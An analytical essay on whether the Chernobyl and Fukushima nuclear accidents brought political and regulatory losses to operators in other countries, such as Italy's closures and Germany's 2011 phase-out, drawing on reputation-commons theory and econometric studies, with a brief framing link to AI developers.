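# Do nuclear accidents abroad punish operators at home? Chernobyl, Fukushima and the question for AI

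## Chernobyl, Fukushima and the companies that run nuclear plants

Two accidents at nuclear power plants have reached the highest level of the international severity scale: Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986, and Fukushima Daiichi, in Japan, which began on 11 March 2011. Both affected companies in other countries that had played no part in them. Some governments dropped plans for new plants, others ordered costly inspections, and Germany closed reactors that were working normally. How regularly an accident abroad brings such losses, and why some countries spare their own companies, are mainly questions about energy policy, but they also bear on artificial intelligence, where one developer's disaster might bring restrictions on developers elsewhere.

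### Operators, regulators and designs

A nuclear plant makes electricity much as a coal plant does, with steam that drives a turbine, but its heat comes from splitting uranium atoms inside a reactor. The operator is the company or state body that runs the plant and holds its licence, which a national regulator grants. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1994 treaty, a regulatory body has the legal authority to grant licences and to regulate a plant from the choice of site to its dismantling (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Convention on Nuclear Safety Text*). Article 9 puts the "prime responsibility" for safety on the licence holder, so the operator cannot pass it to the regulator or to the firm that built the reactor. Article 7 forbids operation without a licence and requires national law to provide for suspending or revoking one. A government that turns against nuclear power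 therefore has a legal means of acting against even an operator with a clean record, though whether it can do so without paying compensation depends on the country.

The treaty also requires states to keep the regulator separate from whoever promotes nuclear energy. Governments were slow to do this, because they had launched the technology themselves and often gave both jobs to one agency. According to Blandford and May's *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, the United States separated the two jobs in 1974, and Japan took its first steps after Fukushima.

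Ownership varies more than the legal roles do. In the United States and Japan most operators are utilities with private shareholders, as the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran Fukushima Daiichi, was in 2011. A state company, Électricité de France, owns France's plants, and ministries ran those in the Soviet Union. In 1986 a state body, the Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB), operated most of the plants in England and Wales. The Institution of Mechanical Engineers' *Why did nuclear power fall out of favour in Britain?* describes how privatisation then put the business on a commercial footing for the first time. The UK government's ninth report under the convention lists two companies as holders of all the site licences. The cost of an order to close a plant therefore falls on shareholders in some countries and on the state in others.

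A reactor design specifies the fuel, the coolant that carries heat away, the moderator that slows neutrons to keep the chain reaction going, the means of stopping that reaction, and the surrounding structure. Operators in many countries run copies or close relatives of the same few designs, but Chernobyl's reactors were of a different type, the Soviet RBMK. It has a graphite moderator and water as coolant, a combination found in no other power reactor in the world, according to *RBMK Reactors* by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body.

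### Chernobyl

A safety test led to the explosion at Chernobyl's Unit 4. The staff wanted to find out whether a turbine that was spinning down could briefly keep the cooling pumps running after a loss of power. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) examines the causes. It is a report of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear matters, by a group of experts who advise the agency's head.

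The test plan called for a thermal power of 700 megawatts. The staff could bring the reactor back up to only 200, but they changed the procedure on the spot and went ahead. By then they had pulled out almost all the control rods, which absorb neutrons and restrain the reaction. In an RBMK under these conditions, steam speeds the reaction up. When the turbine slowed, the pumps on its circuit slowed too, more of the water boiled, and the power rose, which boiled more water. The emergency rods needed 18 seconds to go in fully. Their graphite sections also pushed water out of the bottom of the core as they entered, so the shutdown could at first speed the reaction up. The reactor lacked the single strong shell that surrounds most Western ones. The enclosure around the core could withstand the pressure from two burst fuel channels, but more bursts could lift the 2,000-tonne cover plate and sever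 all the other channels.

The IAEA's experts are not certain what started the surge, but they think the rods probably played a decisive part. Their harshest criticism is of the unapproved changes the staff made to the test, but they also call it "reprehensible" that people had known about the flaw in the rods for so long without removing it. Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had found the flaw in 1983, and the chief designer said he would correct it, but nobody did. The Soviet Union had no strong, independent regulator to force a correction.

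*The Chernobyl accident*, a summary by the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation (UNSCEAR), reports that 30 workers died within a few weeks. The authorities evacuated about 115,000 people in 1986 and relocated about 220,000 more in later years.

The Soviet government announced nothing for two days, and the outside world learned of the accident from radiation monitors at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant. On the morning of 28 April, the monitors at the plant's gates went off as employees passed through, and the radioactivity seemed to come from their shoes. According to *Airborne gamma radiation measurements after the Chernobyl accident*, from Sweden's geological survey (SGU), people at first suspected a leak at Forsmark itself, and the plant sent home everyone it did not need to keep running safely.

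The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) gives a timeline of the rest of the day. The institute heard from Forsmark at about 10 a.m., and reports of raised radiation levels soon came in from other Swedish sites and from Finland and Denmark. Shortly after noon the country's defence research institute, which ran a network of air samplers to detect nuclear weapons tests, examined a fresh filter from Stockholm. The mix of radioactive elements on it pointed to a reactor accident. That morning's winds had come over the Baltic republics, Belarus and Ukraine. By about 1 p.m. the Swedes had cleared their own reactors, ending some three hours of suspicion of Forsmark's operator, and had listed five possible Soviet sites, including Chernobyl.

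### Fukushima

The accident at Fukushima Daiichi began when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake damaged the power lines to the site, according to *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a 2015 report by the IAEA's director general. The three reactors then running shut down as designed, but their fuel kept giving off heat and still needed cooling. A tsunami, 14 metres high according to World Nuclear News' *Fukushima moved to Level 7* (2011), then flooded the site to more than five metres and wrecked the backup power supply. Without cooling, the fuel in Units 1, 2 and 3 melted, and hydrogen exploded in three of the reactor buildings. Between the evenings of 11 and 12 March, the government widened the evacuation zone from a radius of 2 kilometres to 20. More than 100,000 people left their homes because of the radioactive release. The IAEA found no early health effects from radiation among workers or the public.

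Television cameras filmed the explosions at Fukushima from a distance, and stations around the world showed the footage while the crisis was still getting worse. People abroad did not have to infer the accident from radioactive dust, as they had with Chernobyl.

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which has 7 as its top level, dates only from 1990, so Chernobyl was rated 7 in retrospect. Japan's regulator was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. It gave Fukushima a provisional 5 on 18 March 2011 and raised that to a provisional 7 on 12 April. METI's *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating* (2011), the notice issued that day, attributes the change to the size of the release. Level 7 starts at the equivalent of several tens of thousands of terabecquerels of iodine-131 (a becquerel is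 one atomic decay per second). Two Japanese estimates put Fukushima's release at 370,000 and 630,000 terabecquerels, compared with 5.2 million for Chernobyl on the same measure. Fukushima had released roughly a tenth as much, but both accidents are rated 7 because the scale goes no higher.

### "Not here"

After these accidents, operators and officials in other countries gave reasons why their own plants were different. *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, a chapter of Blandford and May's American Academy of Arts and Sciences study, lists the usual ones: we do not build reactors that way, we do not operate them that way, and we understand the physics.

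After Chernobyl, there was a strong argument that Western reactors had a different design. Marshall (1986), the chairman of Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, wrote in the IAEA's bulletin that the West had not adopted the Chernobyl type of reactor and would have been unlikely to license it readily. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, told Parliament in June that the design was different from that of British reactors (Hansard, the official record, 1986). In the House of Lords that November, a minister went further, saying that even the Russians had said that it "could not happen outside Russia" (Hansard, *Chernobyl accident causes*).

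American companies took the same position. *The Exception or the Rule* (Doroshaw, 1986), a hostile account in a magazine critical of multinational business, describes a "furious campaign" to convince the public. The US regulator carried out a review and reached much the same conclusion. *Why Is the US So Anxious to Unlearn the Lessons*, by the regulator's critics at the Union of Concerned Scientists, notes that the regulator relied chiefly on containment, the robust and nearly leak-tight structure that American rules require around a reactor.

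The explanation of the accident changed between 1986 and 1992. In 1986 the Soviet delegation to the IAEA blamed the staff almost entirely. Nuclear professionals in other countries endorsed that view while stressing the differences in design, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. In 1992 the IAEA's experts shifted much of the blame to the reactor, which if anything strengthened the argument that such an accident could not happen abroad. But they also found faults that could occur anywhere, such as poor safety analysis and operators who did not pass warnings to one another. For example, Chernobyl's staff did not know what had caused a 1975 accident at the Leningrad plant, which had the same type of reactor. *Implications of the Chernobyl Nuclear Accident*, from the American research institute Resources for the Future, called the causes of Chernobyl and Three Mile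 Island "not very different". Both accidents involved complacency, and the Soviet design accounted for much of the difference in severity.

That American accident took place on 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open, the staff made matters worse, and part of a reactor core melted. It injured nobody. A presidential commission found that the same kind of valve had failed eleven other times, and that the industry had not shared the experience. That year the American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private inspection body that they fund. Investors and insurers use its ratings, according to the American Academy's chapter, so a bad rating costs an operator money. Joseph Rees described this change in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. The title refers to the American operators, which all worked under one government and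 one regulator.

After Fukushima, foreign operators could reply instead that a plant far from any coast cannot be hit by a tsunami. Blandford and May think none of the usual reasons for dismissing a foreign accident applies to Fukushima, because reactors of the same design stand in many countries, Japanese operators did not work in a fundamentally different way from others, and nobody can predict earthquakes and tsunamis precisely. Their argument is stronger. The reactors melted because the site lost electric power and therefore cooling, and other kinds of flood can cause that too. Before 2011, TEPCO's own trial calculation had produced a tsunami about as high as the one that came, but the company was still studying the matter and had added no new defences when the wave arrived. The IAEA's director general wrote that some of the factors behind the accident were "not unique to Japan". Even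 so, the American Nuclear Society's *Chernobyl* (2011), published for the Chernobyl anniversary in spring 2011, still promised to examine why such an accident could not happen in the United States.

### The industry's own claim

Lord Marshall had good technical grounds for distinguishing British plants from Chernobyl, but repairing the image of nuclear power still took up much of his time in his later years at the CEGB, according to the Churchill Archives Centre (2025), which catalogued his papers. In his 1986 article defending Western reactors, Marshall called the accident a serious setback for the industry. He wrote that its overall effect was much deeper than that of Three Mile Island, though it differed from country to country. He later became the first chairman of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which the operators founded in 1989 in response to Chernobyl.

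WANO's statement for the fortieth anniversary of Chernobyl (WANO, 2026) says the accident taught the industry "how an event at any one plant affects the entire industry". WANO's published history of itself contains almost the same sentence, and adds that Chernobyl ended any illusion among operators that they could work solely within their own companies or countries.

WANO has an interest in making this claim. Its members are the operators, more than 125 of them with over 460 reactors, and the anniversary statement also praises nuclear power as safe, reliable and low in carbon. If every operator suffers for the failures of the worst, every operator has a reason to belong to WANO and let its inspectors in, so the claim is useful to the organisation whether or not it is true. But an industry with plants to build gains little by advertising that one operator's mistake can hurt the others. The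 wording is a bigger problem than the motive, because "affects" could mean a closed plant or a week of bad press, and "entire" ignores the differences between countries that Marshall had noticed within months.

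## What it means for operators in different countries to share a fate

Nobody can test WANO's statement until "affects" stands for a particular kind of loss. The kind that matters here is cross-border shared fate, in which an accident at one operator's plant leads to losses for operators in other countries who had no part in it. A loss counts if it meets three conditions:

1. The accident happened under another state's law, so the operator that loses money answers to a different government and regulator.
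2. The loss falls on an operator that did not cause the accident.
3. The loss comes through opinion, politics or regulation. For example, voters turn against nuclear power, a government closes a plant, or a regulator holds up a licence.

### Losses that do not count

A foreign accident can cost an operator money in other ways, most obviously through radioactive fallout. Dust carried by the wind from Chernobyl disrupted work at Forsmark, and would have done so even if nobody there had objected to nuclear power.

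Two operators may also own reactors with the same design flaw. If the flaw causes an accident at one reactor, the owner of the other has to fix it or shut down. The second reactor was already dangerous before the accident revealed the flaw.

Share prices fall after an accident when investors expect losses from lower demand or costlier regulation. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, cite research showing that the shares of American electric utilities lost value after Three Mile Island. The shares may recover if no plants close. If a government later closes plants, adding the fall in share value to the value of the closed plants counts the same loss twice.

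Justified learning about one's own plant is harder to separate from a shared fate, because it also comes through a regulator. When pressure builds up in the containment around a damaged reactor, the staff may have to let gas out, and a large filter can hold back radioactivity. According to Physics Today's *The past and future of nuclear regulation*, European regulators began to require such filters after Three Mile Island, but American and Japanese regulators did not. At Fukushima, three reactors released unfiltered gas that contaminated the surrounding land. The US regulator's staff then recommended filters, at an estimated $15 million to $20 million per reactor. American operators would have paid for them because of a Japanese accident, but the filters would have corrected a weakness in their own plants.

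If the regulator would have imposed the same cost after learning the same facts from a calculation, with no accident, the cost counts as learning. Many real orders will be only partly learning, since a regulator may know of a weakness for years and act only when the public is watching.

### Two test cases

The operators of the other Chernobyl-type reactors do not meet the test for a shared fate. In 1986 all of these reactors stood in the Soviet Union, so the accident happened under the same state's law, and they all had the same faulty control rods. The money spent on correcting the rods at Leningrad or Ignalina removed a danger that those plants really had. The break-up of the Soviet Union in 1991 put the reactors under the laws of several states, but it did not change the fact that they had shared the flaw. A measure against only the firm, product or design that failed is a targeted restriction,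 and careful regulators would order one even if the public had never heard of the accident.

German operators after Fukushima are a much better example of a shared fate. On 17 March 2011 Germany's environment ministry asked its expert advisers, the Reactor Safety Commission, to review all 17 German plants, and the commission reported on 17 May. According to the ministry's summary, *Reactor Safety Commission-report about nuclear power plants*, the events that cause tsunamis like the one at Fukushima are "practically excluded" for Germany. The commission also found "a higher level of precaution" at German plants against flooding and loss of power. The Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League (2011), an American environmental group, quoted that passage in testimony to the US regulator's advisers. The commission still recommended further analyses and safety measures. On 30 May Chancellor Angela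 Merkel announced that Germany would close all 17 plants by 2022.

The cost of the commission's safety measures counts as learning. The closures meet all three conditions and are an industry-wide restriction, one that applies to all firms of the same kind, including those not involved in the accident.

The German government may have learned something important from Fukushima, that experts' estimates of rare disasters deserve little trust even in a rich country with good engineers. The Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply (2011), which advised the government on the decision, opened its discussion of ethics with risk and the perception of risk. But it is hard to believe that a study of the limits of risk estimates would have led Germany to close 17 reactors without an accident. Under the definition, the operators' loss also counts whether or not the closures were wise. Germany's constitutional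 court later accepted that lawmakers could respond to public fear without new findings about the plants.

### Hostages of each other

The idea of a shared fate comes from one country's nuclear industry. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* draws on well over a hundred interviews to describe how American operators changed after Three Mile Island. In a passage Barnett and King quote from the book, the founding chairman of INPO, the operators' own inspection body, says that "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." He was speaking of an event at a plant "anywhere in our country". The operators' common regulator could punish them all at once, which gave each a reason to care how the others ran their plants.

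Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives two examples of how the American nuclear industry responded to its operators' shared fate. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the firm that had built the reactor, damaging facts about both companies began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle. In another case, INPO leaked damning information about a plant owner to the regulator, and the company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Operators who are hostages of one another have a reason to do both, because both protect the industry's reputation. The settlement did so by keeping information from the public, and the leak by changing how a company was run. Trout thinks AI developers are hostages of one another too, and considers the American nuclear industry an unusually effective case of self-regulation.

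According to Rees's account, operators will police one another when a common authority could punish them all. WANO's version of the idea omits the words "in our country", so it also covers operators who have no common authority. The American case cannot show whether the idea holds for them. It holds only if governments punish their own operators for accidents abroad.

### Why outsiders blame the whole group

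Fear of being punished for a neighbour's accident makes sense only if outsiders do punish the neighbours, and economists have tried to explain why they would. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, Tirole (1996) argues that outsiders judge a member of a group partly by its own record and partly by the group's, because they see each member's record imperfectly. They would ignore the group if they could see each member's record perfectly, and no member would gain by behaving well if they could see none of it.

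The working-paper version, Tirole (1993), applies this to corruption. A customer can offer a supplier either a valuable job or a safer, less valuable one. A share *α* of suppliers never cheat, a share *β* always cheat, and the rest, *γ*, are opportunists, who behave only if a good name pays. A supplier who always cheats still has a clean-looking record with average probability *Y*. The valuable job brings the customer *H* if the supplier is honest and *D* if it cheats. The safer job brings *h* or *d*, with *H* > *h* > *d* > *D*. If *p* is the chance that a supplier with a clean record will behave, the customer offers the valuable job when

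*p*(*H* − *h*) > (1 − *p*)(*d* − *D*).

If the opportunists behave honestly, *p* = (*α* + *γ*) / (*α* + *γ* + *βY*). If they cheat, *p* = *α* / (*α* + (*β* + *γ*)*Y*). To take invented numbers, suppose that half of all suppliers never cheat, a tenth always do, two-fifths are opportunists, and half of the cheats look clean. A supplier with a clean record then has a 95% chance of being honest if the group's opportunists behave, but only 67% if they cheat. A customer who needs to be 80% sure will trust the first group and not the second. Once customers stop trusting a group, its opportunists gain nothing by honesty, so they cheat and the distrust becomes justified. Tirole shows that a single bad period can therefore ruin a group's reputation permanently under some conditions, and that a short crackdown may fail to restore it. Newcomers are then distrusted because of what earlier members did,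 which Tirole calls "the original sin of their elders".

Tirole's model can be applied to nuclear power by treating a government as the customer and operators as the suppliers. It then predicts that operators will suffer for a foreign accident where the people who decide cannot tell good operators from bad ones, that distrust will outlast the accident, and that inspections the public can see and believe will reduce that distrust. Germany is an awkward case for this theory, because the government closed German plants even though its own experts had told it they were better protected. The theory can explain that only if the voters, who knew less than the experts, really made the decision.

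A second explanation can apply even when authorities can tell firms apart. King, Lenox and Barnett, in a 2002 chapter that Barnett and King summarise, called an industry's good name a "reputation commons" because it serves every firm and any firm can damage it. They noted that authorities sometimes punish a whole industry because they cannot tell the firms apart. The United States, for instance, charged all chemical producers a fee for cleaning up toxic dumps because it could not establish whose waste was in them. But authorities may also treat firms alike because a common policy is easier to run, in which case a careful operator gains little by proving that it is careful. The theory predicts that whole industries will be penalised and that firms will spend too little on protecting their shared reputation.

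Barnett and King tested part of this on the American chemical industry by comparing how share prices reacted to accidents before and after a disaster abroad. In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. They looked at 92 other, much smaller accidents between 1980 and 2000 and measured how the shares of 735 companies with chemical operations moved in the five days after each one, relative to what the overall market would predict. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same business about 0.3% of their share value. After Bhopal, it cost them about 1.1%. The loss became negligible after 1989, when the industry's association launched a programme of safety and public outreach called Responsible Care.

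The result suggests that a catastrophe in one country can make investors in another less forgiving of a whole industry. But the evidence for this change is thin, because only about 4% of the observations predate Bhopal. Union Carbide was also an American company, so the disaster was less foreign to American investors than a Japanese utility's accident is to German voters. The study also measured share prices, which reflect only investors' forecasts of the losses that matter here.

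### What the threat is worth

An operator deciding how much to spend on preventing accidents abroad needs an estimate of what they could cost it:

**expected yearly loss = chance of a severe accident elsewhere × chance that one's own government then restricts × value at stake**

An operator's potential losses from an accident abroad include plants that its government might close and projects it might cancel or delay. Nuclear Engineering International reported that William Cavanaugh, then WANO's chairman, told its members that a serious accident anywhere could hold back the revival of nuclear power by another 15 or 20 years. For an operator about to build, that delay could cost more than the closure of an old plant.

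Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are 400 reactors abroad, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe accident in any year. Together they have about a 4% chance of an accident each year, or one accident every 25 years on average. Chernobyl and Fukushima were almost 25 years apart, though two accidents are too few to establish a rate. If the operator's government would respond with restrictions in one case out of ten, and the operator would then lose €10 billion, its expected loss is 0.04 × 0.1 × €10 billion, or €40 million a year.

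Now suppose that a safety programme costing €60 million a year would halve the risk of an accident at the foreign plants. It would save this operator €20 million a year, so the operator would not pay for it alone. Ten operators in the same position would save €200 million a year between them. If they shared the cost equally, each would pay €6 million a year and be €14 million better off.

The answer depends heavily on the chance that governments restrict, which is also the number that anyone knows least about:

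| Chance that the government restricts | Expected loss per operator, € million a year | Saving per operator | Saving for ten operators | Who gains by paying €60 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 2 | 20 | Nobody, even together |
| 10% | 40 | 20 | 200 | Ten together, but none alone |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 1,000 | Even one operator alone |

With these figures, ten operators gain by sharing the cost only if the chance that a foreign accident brings restrictions at home is above 3%. Above 30%, a single operator would gain even if it paid the whole cost. If foreign accidents hardly ever have this effect, operators who pay for safety abroad to avoid restrictions are wasting their money.

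### Why each operator would rather let the others pay

Between those two limits, the operators face a free-rider problem, because the safer plants abroad protect all ten whether or not they contribute. An operator that pays its share gains €14 million, but if it drops out and the other nine keep paying, it gains the full €20 million. The other nine can make the same calculation. The departures might stop when four operators remain. Those four pay €15 million each and still gain €5 million, but if one of them left, the other three would only break even and might give up. Each of the four therefore has a reason to stay, while the other six are protected without paying.

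Barnett and King found that an accident at a member company did less harm to other firms once the Responsible Care programme existed. But members were no better protected from other companies' accidents than non-members were. Earlier research they cite found that members did not cut their pollution any faster than other firms, so the programme may have improved the industry's reputation more than its conduct.

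Free riding is easier to stop when a group's members are close together and somebody can punish them. Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, describe a success among New York's banks, where the failure of one could start a run on the others. From 1853 the banks had a clearing house, an association for settling payments, which later lent to members during panics. It had 50 to 60 members in the years when it acted as a regulator. It required weekly reports, could audit a member's books at any time, and could expel a bank that refused to share the burden. Membership cut a bank's failure rate by 56%. Banks outside the association benefited too, but only members got emergency loans, which gave them a reason to stay. No nationwide clearing house ever emerged. Yue and Ingram think it is nearly impossible for today's chemical companies to monitor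 one another this way, because their operations are spread around the world.

Nuclear plants are at least few, large and easy to find, and American operators have strong ways to keep one another in line. According to Trout, an operator must belong to INPO to buy a policy from the industry's mutual insurer. A 1975 change in the law also requires all American operators to contribute if an accident costs more than the first layer of insurance covers. The regulator can also take away an operator's licence. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, similarly says that effective industry schemes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline members.

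No regulator can close plants in every country. Careful operators' money cannot fully replace such a regulator, because the programme in the example can work only at plants whose owners let it in. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, a study of European chlorine companies, argues that an industry's reputation is increasingly a "weak link" good, meaning its quality depends on the worst contributor. If nuclear safety works the same way, nine excellent operators cannot make up for a tenth that refuses to improve.

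An operator may have little to fear from a nuclear accident abroad. If its government would never restrict its plants in response, its expected loss is close to zero, however much an accident at its own plant would harm operators elsewhere. American operators were all exposed to one another's accidents, but across borders one operator can be exposed to another's accidents without the reverse being true. WANO has to persuade the operator with little to lose to accept peer review, an inspection by staff of other operators that has no legal force.

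## What Chernobyl cost operators outside the Soviet Union

Very few working reactors outside the Soviet Union closed because of Chernobyl. Operators may have lost more in reactors that were never built, but it is hard to say how many of those the accident prevented.

### Italy

In early 1986 Italy had three working nuclear plants, all run by Enel, the state electricity company. Latina and Trino Vercellese were small and dated from the 1960s. Caorso was much larger and had entered commercial service in 1981. A fourth plant, at Garigliano, had broken down in 1978 and never restarted. Enel was also building a big plant at Montalto di Castro, north of Rome.

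In November 1987 Italians voted in a referendum on nuclear power. An Italian referendum can only repeal existing law, so voters could not decide directly whether to close the plants. They answered technical questions instead, such as whether to repeal the rules that let Enel help build and run nuclear plants abroad. "Yes" won on every question, and the government took the result as a rejection of nuclear power as a whole. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Italy*, Latina closed that December and work stopped on a new reactor at Trino, the first of six to a standard design. The government later converted Montalto, which was almost complete, into a conventional power station. In July 1990 it decided to shut Caorso and Trino for good, which left Italy with no nuclear plants. Bellona, an environmental organisation, says the vote was meant to stop nuclear development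 for only five years. The halt lasted much longer, and voters rejected a revival in 2011.

Enel's loss counts as a cross-border shared fate because it resulted from a vote and how the government interpreted it. The Italian state owned Enel, so no private shareholders lost money. In 1999 the state set up another company, Sogin, to take over the closed plants and dismantle them.

But Italy's nuclear programme was in trouble well before Chernobyl. A 1975 national plan called for 20 gigawatts of nuclear capacity at ten sites by 1985. ATOMICA (2014), a Japanese encyclopedia of nuclear energy, reports that progress stalled as local authorities and environmental groups fought the choice of sites. In 1985, Italy had about 1.35 gigawatts running. Most of that came from Caorso, where construction had begun in 1971, according to Altronovecento's *Bisogno di storia. Crescita, declino e resurrezione dell'energia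 nucleare in Italia* (2011). So because of Chernobyl, Enel lost one modern plant, one nearly finished plant, two old ones and a building programme that had hardly moved in a decade.

### Finland and Sweden

Finland stopped building reactors after Chernobyl and did not reverse that decision until 2005, according to Csereklyei (2013) in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*. Its operators could not expand for almost two decades, but they kept their existing reactors.

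Sweden's operators lost less than one might expect, given that radioactive rain had fallen on the country. Swedes had voted in 1980, after Three Mile Island, to give up nuclear power eventually, and parliament had set 2010 as the date. After Chernobyl the government came under immense public pressure to move faster, but Csereklyei recounts that it did not decide to do so. She also notes that no country decided to shut its running plants immediately after either accident. Even Italy took more than a year and a half to close its first plant.

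### The missing reactors

The most ambitious attempt to measure the wider loss is by Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*. They took the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant and counted the operating reactors in each one, year by year, over more than six decades. They then estimated

*y*<sub>it</sub> = *β* × Post<sub>t</sub> + *Γ* × *X*<sub>it</sub> + *γ*<sub>i</sub> + *ε*<sub>it</sub>

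where *y* is the number of reactors that country *i* gained or lost in year *t*, and Post is 1 after Chernobyl and 0 before. *X* stands for other influences such as income, *γ* is each country's usual rate of growth, and *ε* is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The coefficient *β* is the average change after Chernobyl, in reactors per country per year.

| Countries | Number | Simple comparison | Allowing for income | Allowing for each country's own trend |
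|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 34 | −0.30 | −0.68 | −0.61 |
| Democracies in 1985 | 15 | −0.70 | −1.19 | −1.01 |
| Others | 19 | +0.01 | −0.28 | −0.30 |

The fall was much larger in the democracies, which had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985. In the simple comparison, the other countries did not slow down.

Makarin and colleagues use their smallest estimate for all countries to calculate the total number of reactors lost. A loss of 0.301 reactors per country per year, across 34 countries and 38 years, comes to 389 reactors, close to the 441 operating worldwide today. The total depends heavily on the estimate used, as the other two give roughly 880 and 790. It also assumes that countries would have kept adding reactors at their old pace without Chernobyl, and some had little reason to. France was already getting 65 to 70% of its electricity from nuclear power by the mid-1980s, and sometimes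 had to reduce its reactors' output because it had too much capacity.

A more basic weakness of the method is that it compares the years before 1986 with the years after. Anything else that slowed nuclear construction in the 1980s will show up in *β* as an effect of Chernobyl.

### Was the decline already under way?

Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* treats the accident as one of several factors in the slowdown of nuclear construction. In the 1960s, demand for the large, steady supply of electricity that nuclear plants provide grew by 6 or 7% a year. That growth ended with the oil crisis of 1973, which also brought high inflation and interest rates, which are especially hard on plants that cost a lot to build and little to run. Some American projects cost ten times their budgets. After Three Mile Island, American utilities cancelled nearly 100 orders. Worldwide,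 construction starts had already dropped sharply in 1977, two years before that accident and nine before Chernobyl.

Makarin and colleagues find that growth in the number of operating reactors fell immediately after Chernobyl, but the timing makes this hard to attribute to the accident. Reactors take years to build, so a utility that dropped its plans in May 1986 would not have reduced the number of reactors starting up in 1986 or 1987. The shortage of orders in the late 1970s would have reduced it, because a reactor begun in 1976 that took ten years to build would have started up in 1986, and fewer were due to follow. The number of operating reactors would therefore have levelled off at about this time even without the accident.

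*The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian 2023), an earlier abstract of the same project, partly answers this by attributing the reduction to longer construction delays in democracies. A nervous regulator can hold up a nearly finished reactor at once, so delays could produce an immediate fall. Delays can also raise costs, in which case cost is partly a result of the accident rather than a rival explanation. But a delayed reactor can still be completed unless its owner gives up. Construction start dates are better for separating the effect of the accident from that of the shrinking queue.

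Csereklyei did this for 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. She measured the capacity of the reactors each country started building each year, controlling for its energy use and the capacity it had started the year before. She tested the effects of three accidents: Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and a 1969 accident at Lucens in Switzerland. Because nobody knows how long an accident's effect should last, she tried all 30,504 combinations of lengths for each country and kept the one that fitted best. When she pooled the countries, Chernobyl had a clear negative effect on construction. Three Mile Island had no measurable effect worldwide, though it had a large one in the United States.

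Some of the decline might have happened without Chernobyl. When she added a steady downward trend to the equation, the coefficient for Chernobyl shrank by about a third, from −0.82 to −0.54. A version of the equation without accidents showed construction weakening in 1976 and 1977, then falling in 1986 below the level predicted from energy use and past building, where it stayed until her data end. High interest rates and inflation, which feature in most accounts of the industry's troubles, had no significant effect, although she had full figures on them for only a few countries.

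The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Csereklyei interprets the coefficient of −0.82 to mean that 82% more capacity would have been under construction without Chernobyl. But the coefficient is a difference in logarithms, so the usual conversion would give 127%. Neither percentage is reliable, because in most years most countries started no reactors. Zero has no logarithm, so she added one megawatt to every figure. On that scale, going from a 1,000-megawatt reactor to none lowers the logarithm by 6.9. A country would therefore produce a coefficient of −0.82 if, in about one year out of eight, it started no reactor when it would otherwise have started one of that size.

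Her method may also find effects too easily. It chooses the best-fitting length for every accident in every country, which creates many opportunities for a match by chance. For example, it finds that the Lucens accident held back construction in China until 2004, a kind of result she calls highly questionable. It links Finland's long pause to Three Mile Island and not to Chernobyl. An earlier study by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, which she summarises, found that both accidents seriously reduced construction.

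Most likely, the decline in construction starts began in the mid-1970s for economic reasons, and Chernobyl made it deeper and longer. The evidence on construction starts supports this account, but not blaming the accident for 389 reactors. World nuclear capacity kept growing after 1986, though more slowly (GZERO Media, 2026).

For operators, the difference between the accidents may matter more than the exact number. Three Mile Island was heavily publicized and badly hurt the American industry, but in Csereklyei's pooled figures it had no effect on construction in the rest of the world. A foreign accident evidently has to be very bad, or very frightening, to do operators elsewhere much harm.

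### Why democracies?

Makarin and colleagues think that coal, oil and gas companies, which stood to lose business to nuclear plants, took advantage of the public's fear. In a democracy, these companies can give money to politicians.

To test this in the United States, they matched donations from fossil-fuel companies with votes in Congress on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. They compared each member with their own record over time, so a legislator who had always disliked nuclear power would not distort the result. Before Chernobyl, members who received more of this money were no less likely to vote for nuclear power, though they were more often absent. After Chernobyl, members who received more voted for nuclear power less often and against it more often. The shift was concentrated in close votes, where between 40 and 60% of members voted yes.

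The companies' political donations also rose relative to those of other firms, by about 40% in the 1986 election cycle and 49% over the following decade. This evidence is weaker. Both estimates are only borderline statistically significant, and they reflect more companies giving, not clearly larger gifts. The 1986 cycle also began 16 months before the accident, and oil prices had just collapsed, which gave oil companies other reasons to seek support in Congress.

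Newspapers show a similar pattern. The researchers collected articles on nuclear energy from the three largest daily papers in each state in the months around the accident and used ChatGPT to sort them by attitude. Papers that had carried more fossil-fuel advertising before Chernobyl published more anti-nuclear articles after it. Fossil-fuel companies did not buy significantly more advertising, so if money influenced the coverage, it was because editors wanted to keep their existing advertisers.

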